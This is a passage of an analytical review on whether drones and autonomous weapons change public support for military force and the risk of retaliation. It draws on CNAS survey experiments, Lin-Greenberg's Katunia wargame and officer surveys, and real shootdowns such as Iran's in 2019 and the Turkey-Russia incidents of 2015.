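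Alfano and colleagues treat crewed strikes as unpopular, partly because respondents in the CNAS survey usually favoured drones. But when Schneider and Macdonald asked about real adversaries, most people either accepted both kinds of aircraft or rejected both. If crewed strikes were about as popular as drone strikes, something other than public opinion may explain why crewed strikes didn't increase. For example, commanders had more authority over strikes in war zones such as Afghanistan, so the president may have had less control over when crewed strikes took place.

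The study also didn't measure how voters responded. A president who orders more strikes before an election presumably expects them to help, or at least not to hurt, but the reason could equally be that pilots are safe or that killing terrorists is popular. And the pattern can't show whether Obama would have used crewed aircraft, or done nothing, without drones.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

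An autonomous weapon is no safer for its own side than a drone operated from thousands of miles away, so casualty aversion gives people no reason to prefer it. Comparing support for the two therefore shows what people think of taking humans out of the decision.

Protecting soldiers may still help justify such weapons when the alternative is to send people. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of opinion research, describes a 2015 American experiment in which support for autonomous weapons was 61% when they protected soldiers and worked better than the alternatives, and 41% when they were for offensive use and worked no better. The two versions differed in effectiveness as well as protection, so the 20-point gap can't be attributed to casualty aversion alone.

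Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three experiments on a representative American sample on how a system's autonomy affects support for force, trust, and blame for mistakes. Their main findings concern trust and blame. More autonomy made little difference to how reliable people thought the system was, but it reduced interpersonal trust. It also reduced the blame people placed on the military operator when a mistake killed civilians. This may not be a political advantage, because people who blame the operator less may blame the commander or the president more.

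The survey experiment *Algorithmic Aversion?* examined three concerns that might lead people to object to autonomous weapons: that the technology is prone to accidents, that it is unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong, and that automated killing is undignified. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues found that information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

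Gallup found that 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% supported it, but support rose to 53% if other countries developed them first.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence, from a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, ranging from advising human decision makers to using lethal force without human control. Support fell as automation rose, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. For the six uses combined, the best predictor of support was whether people thought AI was generally beneficial, ahead of how hawkish they were. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that everyday experience of AI may shape these opinions more than views about war do.

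## Does losing a drone provoke less retaliation than losing a pilot?

Public support for launching a strike matters at the start of a crisis, but escalation also depends on how the other side responds. Suppose two neighbouring countries claim the same valley. The first decides whether to send an aircraft over it, the second decides whether to shoot the aircraft down, and the first then decides whether to retaliate. If the aircraft is a drone, the decisions to send it and to shoot it down may both be easier, but retaliation may be less likely.

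### An experiment on all three decisions

Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Ben FitzGerald put all three decisions to the public in a survey experiment that CNAS ran in 2016 and published in March 2017. Schwartz was not an author. Half the respondents read about drones and half about crewed aircraft. In every version, their own country or a close ally was in a territorial dispute. They said whether they approved of:

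- sending aircraft into the disputed territory, with a 50% chance that the other side would shoot them down
- shooting down aircraft that the other side had sent there
- responding to the loss of one of their own aircraft by shooting down the next military plane the adversary sent, crewed or not.

The researchers recruited 259 Americans and 263 Indians through Mechanical Turk, and 656 people who knew more about the subject through email and the web. Nearly half of these "experts" had served in the military, and 46% had worked with drones. None of the samples was representative.

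Among the American public, 72% approved of shooting down a drone and 45% approved of shooting down a crewed aircraft, while 23% would retaliate for a lost drone and 64% for a lost crewed aircraft. The experts' answers on retaliation were nearly the same. The Indian respondents leaned the same way on both questions, but neither difference was significant, and they were much more willing than the other groups to retaliate for a drone. CNAS suggests that the dispute with Pakistan over Kashmir has accustomed them to cross-border clashes. If so, restraint may be weakest where drones are most likely to be shot at.

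The result for sending aircraft is less clear. CNAS states that almost 52% of the American public would send drones, and that this "dropped by 10 percent" for crewed aircraft. That is probably a misprint for "dropped to 10 percent", which would fit two other statements by CNAS. CNAS calls the difference significant, but with about 130 people reading each version, a 10-point difference would not be statistically significant. CNAS also describes the 27-point gap on shooting aircraft down as "much smaller" than the gap on sending them.

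Press coverage used other numbers. AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*, a short news item, gives almost 70% for sending drones and 38% for sending crewed aircraft, 71% for shooting down drones and 58% for shooting down crewed aircraft, and 23% for retaliating after losing a drone and 67% after losing a crewed aircraft. It doesn't name the sample. The numbers most likely come from the experts. They aren't the American public's answers, and they are unlikely to be an average of all three groups, because including the Indian respondents would have made the 23% higher.

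Multiplying the three shares for each aircraft gives a rough idea of how easier deployment and weaker retaliation can offset each other.

| Answers used | Send | Shoot down | Retaliate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press figures, drone | 70% | 71% | 23% | 11% |
| Press figures, crewed | 38% | 58% | 67% | 15% |
| US public, drone | 52% | 72% | 23% | 9% |
| US public, crewed, if support fell by 10 points | 42% | 45% | 64% | 12% |
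| US public, crewed, if support fell to 10% | 10% | 45% | 64% | 3% |

The press figures suggest that drones are slightly safer than crewed aircraft. The American public's answers suggest the same if support for sending crewed aircraft fell by 10 points. If it fell to 10%, which is the more likely reading, they suggest that drones are about three times as dangerous, because hardly anyone would have supported sending a pilot.

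Multiplying these approval rates does not give the chance of a clash, because a government whose voters approve of an action by 70% to 30% might take it every time or never. Also, the rival decides whether to shoot, and its public may think quite differently.

### The Katunia wargame

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and a US Air Force reserve officer, studied retaliation in an experiment he describes in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team played the planning staff of an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a crisis, while an observer took notes.

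In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia has shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance plane over Dakastan, an American ally, and the wreckage has landed in Katunia. Four teams read that the plane was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 Liberty and that all four people on board had died. The scenario was otherwise identical.

None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes. They proposed diplomatic protests, a threat of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights, or a show of force near the border. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one team concluded. All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes. Two of them wanted to hit military targets to weaken Katunia's forces, and the third planned to attack any troops who got in the way of recovering the bodies. Two teams were also willing to send American forces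 into Katunia to bring the bodies back.

If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes anyway, there was a 1 in 35 chance (about 3%) that those three would be the teams that lost a crew. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, though seven teams are too few to show how large the effect is. The teams were also less clearly divided than their final plans suggest. *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg's earlier doctoral dissertation (2019), reports that one of the drone teams first agreed to destroy the missile site, then backed down and chose a show of force.

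The players had no live opponent and no voters to answer to. They were also planners, and in a real crisis a president could overrule them and retaliate more or less forcefully than they proposed.

### What the surveys add

Lin-Greenberg checked the wargame result with a survey experiment on 158 American military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses when the rival had shot down a drone, as in the wargame.

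In a survey of 78 officers reported in his dissertation, 21% of those who read about a lost drone chose limited strikes (4 of 19), compared with 57% of those who read about a dead pilot (12 of 21). These groups are small, but some officers did choose strikes over a lost drone, whereas no drone team in the wargame did. An officer who wants to bomb a missile site over a drone will usually lose the argument in a team of four, but a president who wants to do so may not.

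In the wargame, the crewed aircraft always came with four deaths, so the teams could have been reacting to the deaths alone. The surveys separated the effect of a death from the effect of losing a crewed aircraft by varying whether the pilot died, was captured or was rescued by American forces. Among 1,609 members of the American public, the average response on the five-point scale was about 2.6 for a lost drone, 3.2 when the pilot was rescued and 3.5 when the pilot died. Roughly 70% of the difference between losing a drone and having a pilot die therefore remained when the pilot was rescued. Lin-Greenberg suggests that people see firing at a crewed plane as a sign that the enemy is willing to kill, and attribute the pilot's survival to luck.

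### Anger and military calculation

Lin-Greenberg, in his theory of "remote-controlled restraint", gives two main reasons why losing a drone should provoke less retaliation than losing a pilot. Losing a machine should cause less anger, and angry people accept more risk to get even. Planners should also have less reason to weaken the rival's forces, because they have lost little and expect to lose little next time.

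The wargame discussions offer some support for the anger explanation. An army colonel whose team had lost a crew said "the gloves are off", while players who had lost a drone made jokes, and one asked where to bury the survivors. But nobody used words such as "vengeance", and most of the talk was about preventing further attacks. All three teams that lost a crew wanted to reduce Katunia's ability to attack again, and none of the teams that lost a drone did. This favours the military explanation, although officers may have learned to describe anger in strategic terms. Lin-Greenberg notes that their training in the laws of war discourages talk of revenge.

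The military explanation is incomplete, however, because a missile battery that can destroy a Predator can also destroy the next crewed plane. A planner who cared only about future losses therefore had much the same reason to bomb the battery in both versions. Several players on the drone teams worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks. The two sets of teams seem to have differed in how much risk they would take to prevent those attacks. Among the public, more than a third of those who read about a lost drone explained their answer by saying that little was at stake, compared with at most 2% of those who read about a dead pilot.

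### What if drones mean more missions?

Even if each drone incident is less dangerous, governments could cancel the benefit by flying more missions. In the CNAS sample of the American public, multiplying the share for shooting down the aircraft by the share for retaliating gives about 17% for a drone (0.72 × 0.23) and 29% for a crewed aircraft (0.45 × 0.64). If those shares were probabilities, replacing crewed flights with drones would lower the total risk as long as governments flew fewer than about 1.7 times as many missions.

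That calculation, like Lin-Greenberg's theory, assumes that drones replace crewed aircraft. If drones fly in addition to crewed aircraft, the original risk remains and every drone adds a little more. The United States seems to have added drones more than it has replaced crewed flights. *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that American military aircraft flew about nine times as many intelligence and surveillance hours in 2016 as in 2002, while crewed hours stayed roughly constant. But much of the new flying was for counterterrorism, so the increase doesn't show how often drones entered airspace that another state was prepared to defend.

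Drones are also more likely to be shot at. In another of Lin-Greenberg's experiments, 78 officers decided what to do about an armed aircraft approaching a coalition base and ignoring radio calls. About 51% would shoot it down if it was a drone, but only 10% if it had a pilot, although the threat to the base was the same. One officer suggested that the crewed aircraft might be having radio problems. CSIS also points out that a pilot may turn back when fighters appear alongside, but a drone's distant operator may not feel threatened or even see them, which leaves a defender with few options short of shooting.

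Drones can gather intelligence that stops a government from misjudging what its rival is doing, which may prevent some crises from growing. Lin-Greenberg also accepts that a country that keeps losing drones may eventually retaliate, and that one with a small fleet may do so sooner.

In his later book, *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues that drones encourage leaders to use force, which he calls a "moral hazard", and that the resulting operations are less likely to widen. His experiments support both claims but don't show which effect is larger.

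### Real shootdowns

In June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth about $130 million. President Trump said that nobody had been on board and that a crew "would have made a big, big difference". The United States responded with a cyberattack. Trump tweeted that he had called off airstrikes ten minutes before they were due because they were out of proportion to the loss of a drone. The case supports the theory that losing a drone provokes less retaliation, but only narrowly, since by Trump's account the airstrikes nearly went ahead.

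When North Korea shot down a crewed American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, the United States mobilised a large force but didn't strike North Korea either. The two cases are fifty years apart and involve different enemies, so they make a poor comparison.

Turkey and Russia provide a better comparison. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia denied losing any aircraft and took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and a Russian pilot died. Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a supply convoy in Syria, deployed warships with air defences and imposed sanctions. Both incidents involved the same two governments and the same war, which rules out many other explanations. Russia could also deny that the drone was its own, which is much harder to do when a pilot has died.

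*Drone Proliferation* (Catalano Ewers, Fish and colleagues, 2017), which Horowitz also co-authored, lists further shootdowns by Israel, Syria and Pakistan that led to no escalatory retaliation. The list covers known incidents and is not a systematic count. The report warns that states could still miscalculate because they haven't agreed how to treat attacks on drones.

CSIS describes an example from February 2018, when Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria and that Israel believed was armed. Israeli jets then bombed the base it had come from. Syrian missiles brought down one of the jets, whose two pilots ejected and survived, and Israel attacked twelve more Iranian and Syrian targets. Israel, rather than Iran, started this escalation because it thought that losing the drone wouldn't be enough to deter Iran from trying again. Experiments that test only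 how a country responds to losing its own drone don't account for escalation by the side that shot it down, and neither does the three-stage calculation.

More recent events in Europe fit the finding that governments shoot at drones more readily than at crewed aircraft. According to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Russia frequently flew drones into NATO territory in 2025, and NATO countries typically tried to shoot them down. When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down, and Estonia expelled a Russian diplomat.
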